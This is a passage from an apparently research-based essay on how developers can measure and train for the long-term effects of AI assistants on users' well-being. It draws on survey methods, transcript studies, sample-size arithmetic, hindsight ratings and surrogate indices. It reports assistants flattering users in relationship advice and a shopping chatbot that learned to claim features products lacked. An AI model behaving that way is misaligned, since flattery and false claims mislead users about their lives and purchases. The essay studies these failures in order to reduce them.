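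The trials were also short, with the longest lasting four weeks. Engagement changed so much in that time that extrapolating any of the effects to a year would be risky. Small losses of satisfaction might add up, or people might get used to the flattery and discount it. Kirk and colleagues used a Llama model from 2024, and the teams led by Ibrahim and Luettgau used versions of GPT-4o from the same year. Newer models may behave differently. Relationship-seeking rose between 2023 and 2025, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in sycophancy across the models they compared.

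Luettgau and colleagues ran their model with a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. The filter replaced only 0.09% of replies, but an ordinary product might let some of these through. The trials also recruited from the general population, so people in crisis and very heavy users were probably too few to affect the averages.

Finally, the researchers paid participants to keep coming back. This kept dropout low, so the groups stayed comparable, but real users can leave a neutral assistant for a more flattering one if they get bored, or stop using a flattering one if they tire of it. In the longer trials, the researchers asked people whether they wanted more, but they could not observe retention, the measure Turley prioritizes most at ChatGPT.

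## How effects outside the conversation can be measured

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot felt better after each conversation but were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people. Whether that left them better or worse off depends on what makes a life go well. A developer who surveys users takes a position on this by choosing what to ask.

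### Three theories of well-being and their questionnaires

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes. Hedonists think well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people in themselves, not only because people enjoy or want them.

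The WHO-5 is the questionnaire closest to hedonism, and *Cross-National Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index Within Adolescent Populations* describes it as a measure of hedonic well-being. People say how often in the past two weeks five positive statements were true of them, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". Each answer scores from 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by four gives a score from 0 to 100. A change of 10 points matters clinically, according to *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees. Mood ratings taken right after a chat measure much the same thing over a few minutes.

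The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. It would give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, and they wouldn't know that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. Hedonists can reply that this intuition may be wrong. An assistant's advice can put a user in a very similar position. If it wrongly convinces a user that a failing relationship is healthy, the user may score very well on the WHO-5 for as long as the belief lasts.

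Desire theories avoid this problem, since that user wants a healthy relationship and doesn't have one. They face a different problem, which Derek Parfit illustrated with an imaginary drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. The supply never runs out. If well-being were the number of satisfied desires, starting the drug would improve a person's life. Measuring benefit by retention has the same flaw, because a product can create the wish to return and then satisfy it. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if they were fully informed.

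The Satisfaction with Life Scale arguably fits this version best. It asks people how far they agree with five statements, including that their life is close to their ideal. Researchers disagree about what the answers mean. *Evaluating flourishing*, a comparison of questionnaires, classes the scale as strictly hedonic. Tamberg, Fisch-Romito and Steinberger (2026), in *Determinants of Well-Being*, describe another view, that people answer such questions by adding up goods such as health and relationships. They also point out that wording affects the answers, since people asked to place their life on a ladder tend to think more about wealth and power.

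Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring more specific outcomes, including less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. These outcomes also fit a desire theory of well-being, and they are easier to connect to the assistant's advice than a user's general rating of their life.

A common objective list is the psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Another is the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, from which Zhang and colleagues took the six statements in their study of Character.AI users. Someone has to decide what goes on such a list, and Novak and Kiknadze (2024) observe in *Does the good life feel good?* that a list is hard to refute even though another could easily replace it. Philosophers also object that a list can count something as good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it.

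Lists can include things that researchers wouldn't discover by asking people how they feel. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. To detect the loss of expertise, a researcher would have to test what people can do without the AI.

The three kinds of measure can disagree about the same person. Suppose the user who writes every week about a partner's slow replies receives three months of reassurance, with these invented results:

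| Theory | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | WHO-5 (0 to 100) | 48 | 60 |
| Satisfied desires | Satisfaction with Life Scale (5 to 35) | 21 | 21 |
| List of goods | Relationships score from a PERMA questionnaire (0 to 10) | 7 | 5 |

The user's anxiety has fallen by more than the 10 points that count as clinically meaningful. But they have never raised the subject with their partner, and the two have grown apart. The user's satisfaction with life as a whole hasn't changed, perhaps because the calm and the distance cancel out. Novak and Kiknadze describe another view, that an emotion is good when it is appropriate or helps a person function. If the partner really was losing interest, some of the anxiety the user lost was useful.

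A developer who used only the WHO-5 would count this as a success. A combined score could hide the conflict. Zhang and colleagues averaged their six answers, so a two-point rise in good mood would cancel a two-point fall in belonging. It is safer to use at least one measure of each kind and report them separately. If they all move in the same direction, the developer doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute.

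### Asking users and the people around them

A follow-up survey is the simplest way to collect these answers. The developer asks the same questions before and after some period, as most of the trials did. A survey can cover many people cheaply, but it depends on their memory, and two surveys a year apart can miss changes in between. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least three rounds of surveys, or short questions that people answer during their daily lives.

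Diaries of this kind could help show whether companion apps comfort people every evening while slowly lowering their usual mood. A few questions a day, some after chats and some at random times, would record both the comfort and the usual mood. Keeping a diary is tiring, though, and regular questions about loneliness may make people notice it more or do something about it.

Friends and relatives can report changes that the user doesn't recognise. Anderson and colleagues draw on press accounts in which families of people harmed by chatbots described weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal, lost sleep and grandiosity, and rarely blamed a single catastrophic reply. These accounts show what to look for, but they can't show how common such harm is because they cover only cases that had already gone badly. To estimate that, researchers would have to ask a friend of every participant the same questions,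 including friends of participants who seem fine. Friends also see only part of a person's life, and some are not neutral. The partner in the example might well describe the relationship differently from the user.

### Phone sensing and delayed features

A phone can record movement, calls, screen time and the presence of other phones nearby. With consent, researchers can use these records to estimate how much time someone spends with other people, without relying on that person's memory. They learn much less about how good that time was. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, satisfaction fell but time with others did not, so phone records alone would have missed the drop.

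None of these measures shows what would have happened without the assistant. Zhao and colleagues tested this by taking assistants away from people for two weeks, but a company can make a similar comparison without removing anything. When it releases a new feature, such as memory of past conversations, it can give the feature to a random half of consenting users at once and to the rest three months later, and survey both groups in the meantime. The comparison ends when the second group gets the feature, so it may miss effects that take longer than three months to appear.

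Many people who receive a feature will ignore it, which lowers the average effect measured. If one in five people use it and the effect on them is 0.20 standard deviations, the average effect on the whole group is only 0.04. Comparing only the people who chose to use the feature with those who didn't would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the two groups may already differ in other ways.

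### What transcripts contain

Developers already have some evidence about users' lives from what people tell the assistant. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant was disempowering people. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or makes their value judgements or actions less true to their own values.

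A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compared this potential to that in a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. This creates the potential for harm even if the doctor does everything right. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the team worked with statistics and summaries of groups of similar conversations.

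Severe potential to disempower the user was rare. The most common severe kind, in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

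The team also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some wrote "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, sometimes by ending relationships. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so a survey about regret would have missed these cases, though a friend might have noticed them.

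Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so. That is plausible, but errors by the rating model could also inflate the figures. A rate of 0.048% is about one conversation in 2,100, so a model that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 could produce the whole figure. When the team compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of severity. This measure counts a mild case rated as moderate as agreement, but the 8% figure depends on telling mild cases from moderate ones.

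Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a narrower set of conversations, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. These roughly 38,000 conversations made up about 6% of a sample from March and April 2026. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of them, and relationships for 12%.

Anthropic's study of Claude transcripts found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and identified a likely reason. Users disputed Claude's answers in 21% of those conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not. Anthropic could not have learned this from a survey a month later. Transcripts are the best evidence of what the assistant did, and developers can use them to identify specific behaviour to correct.

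Transcripts are much weaker evidence of what happened after a conversation than of what was said in it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from a transcript whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked. About 22% of people mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a professional. Some said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and they might otherwise have had no advice at all. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance to find out what they did with it.

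Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations. If the user with the slow partner starts a new chat every Sunday, each chat may look harmless, and the pattern that worries Anderson and colleagues won't appear in their data.

### How many people a study needs

Most of the effects in the trials were small, and small effects are expensive to detect. Suppose a developer gives two versions of an assistant to two groups of equal size and compares their average well-being later. The number of people needed in each group is about

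n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the true difference between the versions in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups' averages.

A study needs 392 people per group to detect an effect of d = 0.20, the size of the fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. To detect d = 0.05, it needs 6,272 per group. An effect a quarter of the size takes sixteen times as many people because the required sample size is inversely proportional to d squared. If only one user in five takes up a feature, the average effect across all users is a fifth as large, so the study needs 25 times as many people as it would if everyone did.

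These figures include only people who answer the final survey. In the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues, 37% of participants came back. At that rate, detecting an effect of 0.05 would require about 17,000 recruits in each group, or 34,000 in total. Researchers can reduce the number needed by adjusting for each person's starting score. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, the study needs about half as many people.

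The trial by Kirk and colleagues, one of the largest so far, enrolled about 2,000 people for four weeks. A university team would struggle to follow 34,000 people for a year, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit them easily. Such companies are therefore best placed to find small, slow effects, though they also have the most to lose from finding them.

A small average effect, such as 0.05 standard deviations, can also hide harm to a few users. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that effect is an average fall of one point, which could mean a clinically important fall of 10 points for one user in ten and no change for the rest.

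A study should report how many people got much worse, as Luettgau and colleagues did. It needs a comparison group for this count too, because some people's scores fall by 10 points in any month for reasons unrelated to AI. It also needs more people, because detecting a rise from 6% to 7% in the share who get much worse takes about 9,500 people in each group.

### Who answers, and how

A larger sample doesn't correct the bias that arises when harmed users are less likely to answer a survey. Suppose an assistant lowers the follow-up rating W from 6 to 3 for a tenth of its users and leaves everyone else at 6. The true average is 5.7. If 40% of the unharmed users answer the survey but only 10% of the harmed ones do, 37% answer overall and their average is 5.92. The survey shows a drop of 0.08 instead of 0.3, so it misses nearly three quarters of the harm.

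Dropout can also create an apparent harm. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. The difference may reflect who returned rather than a decline in satisfaction. Each additional standard deviation of well-being at the start lowered the odds of returning by about 27%, and each additional standard deviation of intensity of use lowered them by about 37%. The team's statistical correction can't account for things the first survey didn't measure, such as a crisis that began afterwards.

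Studies without random assignment also risk reverse causation, because loneliness may lead to heavy use rather than result from it. Researchers can reduce this risk by adjusting for anything that affects both later use and later well-being, such as earlier loneliness or illness.

Studies of these effects should not adjust for the steps by which an effect occurs. Tamberg and colleagues give the example of unemployment insurance, which helps people partly by maintaining their standard of living. A study that held the standard of living constant would underestimate the benefit. Similarly, a study of companion apps that held time with friends constant would leave out any harm the apps do by reducing that time.

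Even people who answer every survey may get used to a change. Tamberg and colleagues note that changes in living conditions often affect mood and life satisfaction only briefly, a pattern known as the hedonic treadmill. A user who loses touch with two friends might feel worse in March but report their usual life satisfaction by December. A hedonist would say the user has recovered, but under an objective list theory that includes friendship, the user is still worse off. Researchers should therefore ask about facts, such as how many friends someone saw last week, as well as feelings, and ask early enough to catch a temporary fall in mood or life satisfaction.

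Some participants give the answers they think the researchers want. They are more likely to do this if they know which version of the assistant they have, or if the assistant itself asks whether it has helped. An outside organisation can reduce this bias by asking about participants' lives without mentioning the assistant. If a developer trains a model on participants' answers, the model may also learn to influence the answers.

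### From a whole model to a single reply

A well-run trial shows whether one version of an assistant left people better off than another, but it provides very little information about which reply made the difference. A user who has 30 conversations of eight replies each receives 240 replies before answering one question about their life. A low score might be due to one terrible suggestion, slight flattery in all 240 replies, or a question the assistant never asked.

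Testing replies one at a time is impractical. Suppose two versions of an assistant differ in their effect by 0.20 standard deviations, and each of 240 replies contributes equally to that difference. Each reply would then contribute less than 0.001 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 22.6 million people in each group. Researchers instead vary a trait that many replies share, such as friendliness or sycophancy. These studies can support an instruction to flatter less, but researchers can't use them to identify which reply in the sixth week should have been different. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse as the delay grows and other events affect the outcome.

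Without random assignment, it can be hard to attribute an effect even to a whole model. In feedback that users sent to Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common after May 2025, around the time Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. They don't attribute the rise to those models, because the kind of people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem because they couldn't check whether Character.AI changed its models or rules during their study.

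Improvements are just as hard to explain. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship dilemmas and found half as much sycophancy in its relationship guidance as in the previous version's. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because so much else changed between the two models.

### Privacy and the cost of not knowing

All of these methods require a company or researcher to learn more about people's lives. A leak of records linking chats to depression scores and locations could do serious damage. Some of the information would also concern people who never agreed to take part, such as a partner the user mentions.

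Follow-up interviews already raise these issues. Under the terms for its Anthropic Interviewer tool, Anthropic collects people's answers along with account data. It may combine the answers with summaries of how they use Claude, compare them across studies, and share them with outside researchers or journalists, subject to choices people make in the session. Linking answers to usage makes the data more sensitive, but it also makes the data useful, because researchers can learn little about Claude from an answer about someone's mood unless they also know how that person used it.

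Stricter privacy protection makes mistakes harder to find. In a pilot programme, Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each without seeing any of them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only categories and percentages. Anthropic found that the results depended on how the questions were worded, and that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions that had worked well on a public set of conversations produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude.

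When nobody measures effects outside the conversation, the minority of users who are harmed bear most of the consequences. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Without follow-up, neither the company nor the public can find out how many of these lead to harm.

A developer can measure these effects without monitoring every user. A study of 34,000 people would cover about one in every 30,000 users of a service with a billion. Participants could give explicit consent and answer short surveys without sharing their locations or messages. That seems a reasonable request if it shows whether a widely used assistant makes people's lives slightly worse. Phone sensing and reports from friends are more intrusive and are better kept for small studies of people at particular risk, with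 the friends' consent as well.

People who are ashamed of their reliance on a chatbot, or who believe it has uncovered a conspiracy against them, may be the least likely to consent to a survey. Transcripts include these people, so a developer could use the transcripts to estimate whom the surveys are missing.

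## How a measured outcome can enter training

A developer that asks users how they are doing a month after a conversation can use the answers to decide whether to release a model, to write the principles that guide training, to set a minimum that the model must meet during training, or to calculate part of the score that the model is trained to maximize. Each use gives the answers more influence over the model than the one before, so errors in them do more damage.

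### Release tests and written principles

In a release test, the developer measures how each version of the assistant affects users and holds back any version that leaves them worse off. The test needs only one average per version, which a randomised trial provides. Training never uses the measure, so the model can't learn to exploit it. But the developer can only choose between versions that already exist. If every version gives the user with the slow partner reply A, which is reassuring, the test won't produce one that gives reply B, which suggests asking the partner.

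The result may also take too long to arrive. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities compared what they knew about long-term effects. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting from three days to three months. Participants agreed that they can't run experiments long enough to observe the business results they care about most, so they extrapolate from short ones. An AI developer has the same problem, since it may replace a model before a six-month result comes in.

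A developer can turn a measured outcome into a written principle and reuse it for later models. If trials show that sycophantic advice leaves people less satisfied with their friends, for example, the developer can tell its annotators or an AI judge to mark down unwarranted agreement. According to Denton and colleagues, evidence about long-term effects rarely influences training this way, because it usually arrives after developers have built the model. A principle also leaves out the size of an effect and the conditions in which researchers found it, so a judge told to penalise flattery can't work out from the instruction whether a particular compliment does any harm.

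### A floor or a weight

To use a floor or a target, the developer needs an outcome for every reply the model writes in training, including replies that no user has seen. The developer therefore has to fit a second model that predicts the later outcome from the prompt and the reply, much as the reward model predicts approval.

Let W now be the change in a user's well-being a month later, in standard deviations. Suppose it is −0.3 after reply A, which raters score at 4.6, and +0.4 after reply B, which they score at 4.1. With a constraint, training looks for the model that maximises

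E[r] subject to E[W] ≥ w.

If the floor w is 0, users must not end up worse off on average. A model that always gives reply A does not meet this constraint. If the model gives reply B to a share p of users and reply A to the rest, the average outcome is −0.3 + 0.7p, which reaches 0 when p is 3/7. The highest-rated model that meets the constraint therefore gives reply B to about 43% of users and reply A to the other 57%, who end up worse off. The developer can prevent this by setting a separate floor for each kind of conversation or group of users, but each floor then needs its own reliable estimate.

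With a target, training maximises

E[r + λW].

Reply A scores 4.6 − 0.3λ and reply B scores 4.1 + 0.4λ, so reply B scores higher only when the weight λ exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. At a weight of 0.5, reply A scores 4.45 and reply B scores 4.30. At a weight of 1, reply A scores 4.3 and reply B scores 4.5.

A floor on average W also implies a weight on W. A common way to train under such a constraint is to raise the weight while the average is below the floor and lower it while the average is above. In the example, the weight settles at 0.71, where the two replies score the same. If the average is already above the floor without any weight on W, the weight falls to zero and training rewards only approval.

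### Who chooses the weight

The threshold of 0.71 depends on the units. It means that one standard deviation of well-being counts as much as 0.71 points on a five-point rating scale. On a reward model's scale, the threshold is 0.88 if 65 of 100 judges prefer reply A, the comforting answer, which puts it about 0.62 ahead. If 90 judges prefer it, the threshold rises to about 3.1, because the later outcome needs more weight to overturn a larger lead.

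*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned to ask clarifying questions in simulated customer service tasks and then asked unnecessary ones in ordinary conversations. The team added two automated graders to the preference reward. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. The team multiplied the reward by a factor from each grader and based the weight of each flag on its precision, meaning how often human labels confirmed it. The unnecessary questions became less common.

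Precision measures whether a grader is right about what a reply contains. It doesn't measure how much the problem matters to the user, which λ has to represent. If a grader flagged reply A as needless reassurance and multiplied its rating by any factor below 0.89, reply B would come out ahead. A developer could choose 0.85 or 0.95 without changing the grader's accuracy. The first grader in the Beam report might also penalise an assistant for asking whether the user has talked to their partner.

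Anderson and colleagues would let the weights vary with the context and with the role the user has chosen for the assistant. They also want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for, so that users and auditors can compare its behaviour with its stated aim. Denton and colleagues want the choice to be explicit about whose welfare counts, over what period and according to which values. Disclosure would at least let outsiders dispute the value of λ, although it would not settle what that value should be.

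### Credit for a result that arrives late

Even with an agreed weight, the training method must determine which of the many replies before a survey to encourage. The simplest method gives every reply the same credit. If the user ends the month better off than expected, all the replies become more likely, including the bad ones. These errors cancel out over enough users, but the number required is impractically large. Anderson and colleagues warn that training then tends to follow whatever signal is frequent and easy to obtain, which for an assistant is the user's approval.

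The easiest remedy they propose is to score each reply for markers that psychologists associate with well-being. A judge might check whether the reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider the other person's perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from agreement. Reply A does badly on the first marker because it settles an ambiguous situation too soon. Scoring these markers requires no follow-up data during training, but someone has to show beforehand that they lead to better lives. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some evidence that avoiding flattery does. Inviting users to take another perspective might help as much, but it needs its own trial. A model could also learn to add a sentence about the partner's point of view to every answer, which would raise its score but might not help the user.

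A value model, which takes more work to build, reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how things will turn out for the user. Training can then reward replies that raise the predicted outcome. To build one, a developer needs many conversations linked to later outcomes. Ordinary records could bias the model, because anxious people probably ask for reassurance more often and also fare worse. The model might then predict a bad outcome after any reassuring reply, and training would penalise reassurance for outcomes that came from the users' anxiety. Assigning different versions of the assistant at random would reduce this problem.

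One way to use these predictions is potential-based shaping, a technique that reinforcement learning researchers introduced in 1999. If Φ(s) is the predicted outcome at point s in the conversation, moving from s to the next point s′ earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount, γ is 1 and each reply earns the change in the prediction. Here is an invented conversation about the slow partner:

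| Event | Prediction afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation begins | 0.1 | none |
| Assistant says the partner is probably busy | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Assistant asks what the silence usually means | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Assistant suggests asking the partner | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| User reports an outcome of 0.4 a month later | none | +0.1 |

The last reward is the real outcome minus the final prediction. The rewards add up to 0.3, which is the real outcome minus the prediction at the start. Since the assistant can't affect the starting prediction, it gains nothing overall by raising the predictions along the way, and the best policy is the same as without shaping.

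This guarantee depends on collecting the real outcome. If the developer skips the survey and trains on predictions alone, the total becomes the final prediction minus the first, and the model learns to raise the prediction whether or not the user benefits. Shaping also can't correct a badly chosen outcome. Anderson and colleagues point out that it helps assign credit, but someone still has to specify the goal.

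Their most demanding proposal is to compare whole conversations, preferring those that end in less regret or greater clarity over those that end with the user wishing they had seen the problem sooner. The developer doesn't have to divide credit among replies, but it has to collect outcomes over weeks or months. Each comparison also provides little information. If one style of conversation is better by 0.20 standard deviations, a randomly chosen user who received it will do better than one who received the other style only about 56% of the time. The other 44% of comparisons would favour the worse style because of other differences between the two users' lives.

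Anderson and colleagues want to combine these signals with separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and the user's agency. They would also set explicit bounds on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouragement to escalate. They have not yet trained an assistant this way, so how well the parts would work together is unknown.

### Ratings given with hindsight

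Another approach is to ask people for ratings after they have seen the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an ordinary rating depends on the judge's forecast of what will happen, which the assistant's answer can influence. An answer that makes the user too optimistic then earns a better rating. They instead have a language model simulate what the user does and what follows, and show the judge the simulated result before asking for a rating.

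They tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about three products only by asking the chatbot. The shopper scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the shopper and the world, and produced 10,000 comparisons for training.

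When Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the shoppers' real score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and the real score. Tests on restaurant recommendations and course advice showed a similar pattern.

In a subsequent test, 200 people used the trained chatbots and rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

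| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Although Liang and colleagues trained only on shopping, hindsight training also made the model more accurate on a test of false statements, raising its average score from 0.44 to 0.50. The result on a sycophancy test changed little, from 68.5% to 66.7%.

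Shopping is an unusually favourable case because the simulator can check facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution. It has no such fact to check when predicting how a partner will react to an awkward question. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do limited harm as long as the assistant's answer can't influence them, so they keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. That separation is harder in personal advice, since almost all the simulator's information about the partner would come from what the user says in the chat. A simulator built from a sycophantic model might also predict that flattered users do well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated chains of events may need more than one simple simulated outcome.

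Some hindsight is available without simulation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on what users write next. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the complaint shows what the answer should have been. Training then moves the model towards the reply it would have given if it had seen the complaint first. This needs no surveys and works well for mistakes that users notice at once. But it relies on what users write in the chat, and a user whose relationship ends in March may never return to complain about advice from January.

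Training on delayed outcomes has mostly taken place in simulations. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to run simulated businesses where a decision may take weeks to have an effect. The model trains on four businesses, with a fifth business used for development and a sixth kept for evaluation. To assign credit, the method restores a business to one morning between day 60 and day 85 and runs it forward in four different ways. All four runs have the same history and the same future random events, so any difference between them comes from the decisions.

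Nobody can repeat a month of a user's life under the same conditions. Denton and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that developers had not yet systematically turned evidence about long-term psychological and social effects into training objectives. The systems that come closest learn from simulated consequences or from users' behaviour in the product, such as giving hearts or continuing a conversation.

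### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out when early measures, such as an answer after one week, can legitimately replace a late outcome, such as an answer after six months. The method combines two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received which treatment and the early measures, but not the late outcome. The second records the early measures and the late outcome for a group of people, but not who received the treatment. Researchers use the second dataset to learn how the early measures predict the late outcome, then apply that prediction to the experiment. The predicted late outcome is called the surrogate index.

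In the simplest case, the calculation is a weighted sum. Suppose an older study found that each standard deviation increase in clarity at one week predicts an increase of 0.2 in well-being at six months, and each standard deviation increase in contact with other people predicts an increase of 0.3. If a new version of an assistant raises clarity by 0.10 standard deviations and lowers contact by 0.05, its effect on the index is 0.10 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.005, which is close to zero. A developer who measured only clarity would have reported an improvement.

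The index gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: the experiment compares like with like, which random assignment ensures.
- Surrogacy: once researchers know the early measures, knowing who received the treatment tells them nothing more about the late outcome.
- Comparability: the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and estimated them using the first six quarters of data from Riverside and long-term data from three other sites. The estimate was close to the effect observed over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

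For an assistant, surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements, which predict purchases as long as the advertisements are informative. Clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Users' ratings of a conversation could fail in the same way. They may predict well-being among users of an honest assistant but stop predicting it once the developer trains a model to raise them. Using several early measures makes this less likely, but researchers can't check whether the assumptions hold from the two sets of data alone and have to wait for the late outcome at least once.

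*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that if something unmeasured affects both early and late results, the index overestimates the long-term effect. A change can even raise early engagement and lower later retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Sigerson and colleagues identify a further problem with any permanent change to a service, and it applies to assistants too. People keep using the changed service after the early measurement, so it keeps affecting them in ways the measurement can't reflect.

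Industry experience is more encouraging than these warnings. The workshop participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. An early measurement of the outcome itself was often hard to improve on with a more elaborate index. By analogy, a developer interested in users' well-being at six months might do best to ask them about it at one week.

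The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook removed several quality checks from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with impressions up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Flattery seems closer to these cases than to a typical Netflix experiment, because it makes an answer more pleasant without making it better. All of these results concern activity on a platform, and whether well-being behaves similarly is untested.

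Some evidence suggests that training on an index can work. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers chose how to treat customers by optimising a surrogate index for 18-month revenue, then later compared the index's estimates with the real figures. After the first month, the estimates were indistinguishable from the real effect. A policy that optimised one to six months of revenue directly did not do detectably better than the company's existing policy. However, revenue is far easier to record than a friendship, and the researchers could check every estimate.

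A workshop participant described how an early measure can stop predicting a later one once a company acts on the link between them. Suppose past experiments show that changes which bring users back on day 7 also bring them back on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. More users would return on day 7, but the reason day-7 returns used to predict day-60 returns would be gone.

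### What happened with recommender systems

Social media companies have already tried to find a better training goal than engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show why even a company that wants only to benefit its users can fail. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take them away.

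In their model, a user has a thoughtful self, which knows what is worth the time, and an impulsive self, which reacts to the next item. Let v be the average value of an item while the user's real interest lasts, and c the value of doing something else. After each item, real interest continues with probability q. Once it has gone, impulse still keeps the user there with probability p at each step. The expected length of a session and its net value to the user are

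length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − c)/(1 − q) − pc/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the time when the user is really interested, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps them there. With v at 1.4 and c at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.0 |
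| Still more tempting | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |
| More lasting interest | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 2.8 |

A seven-item session can mean that the user gained nothing or that they gained more than before, and the company can't tell which from length alone. If the company makes the content any more tempting than in the third row, the user's thoughtful self expects to lose by visiting, and the user quits abruptly. People who delete their accounts may therefore have been among the heaviest users shortly before.

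The model is deliberately simple, and it assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the user's real ones, which is a philosophical choice. Temptation and quality can also rise together in the model, in which case engagement is a good guide up to a point and a bad one after that. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a company needs some information besides users' behaviour, and that even a little can help.

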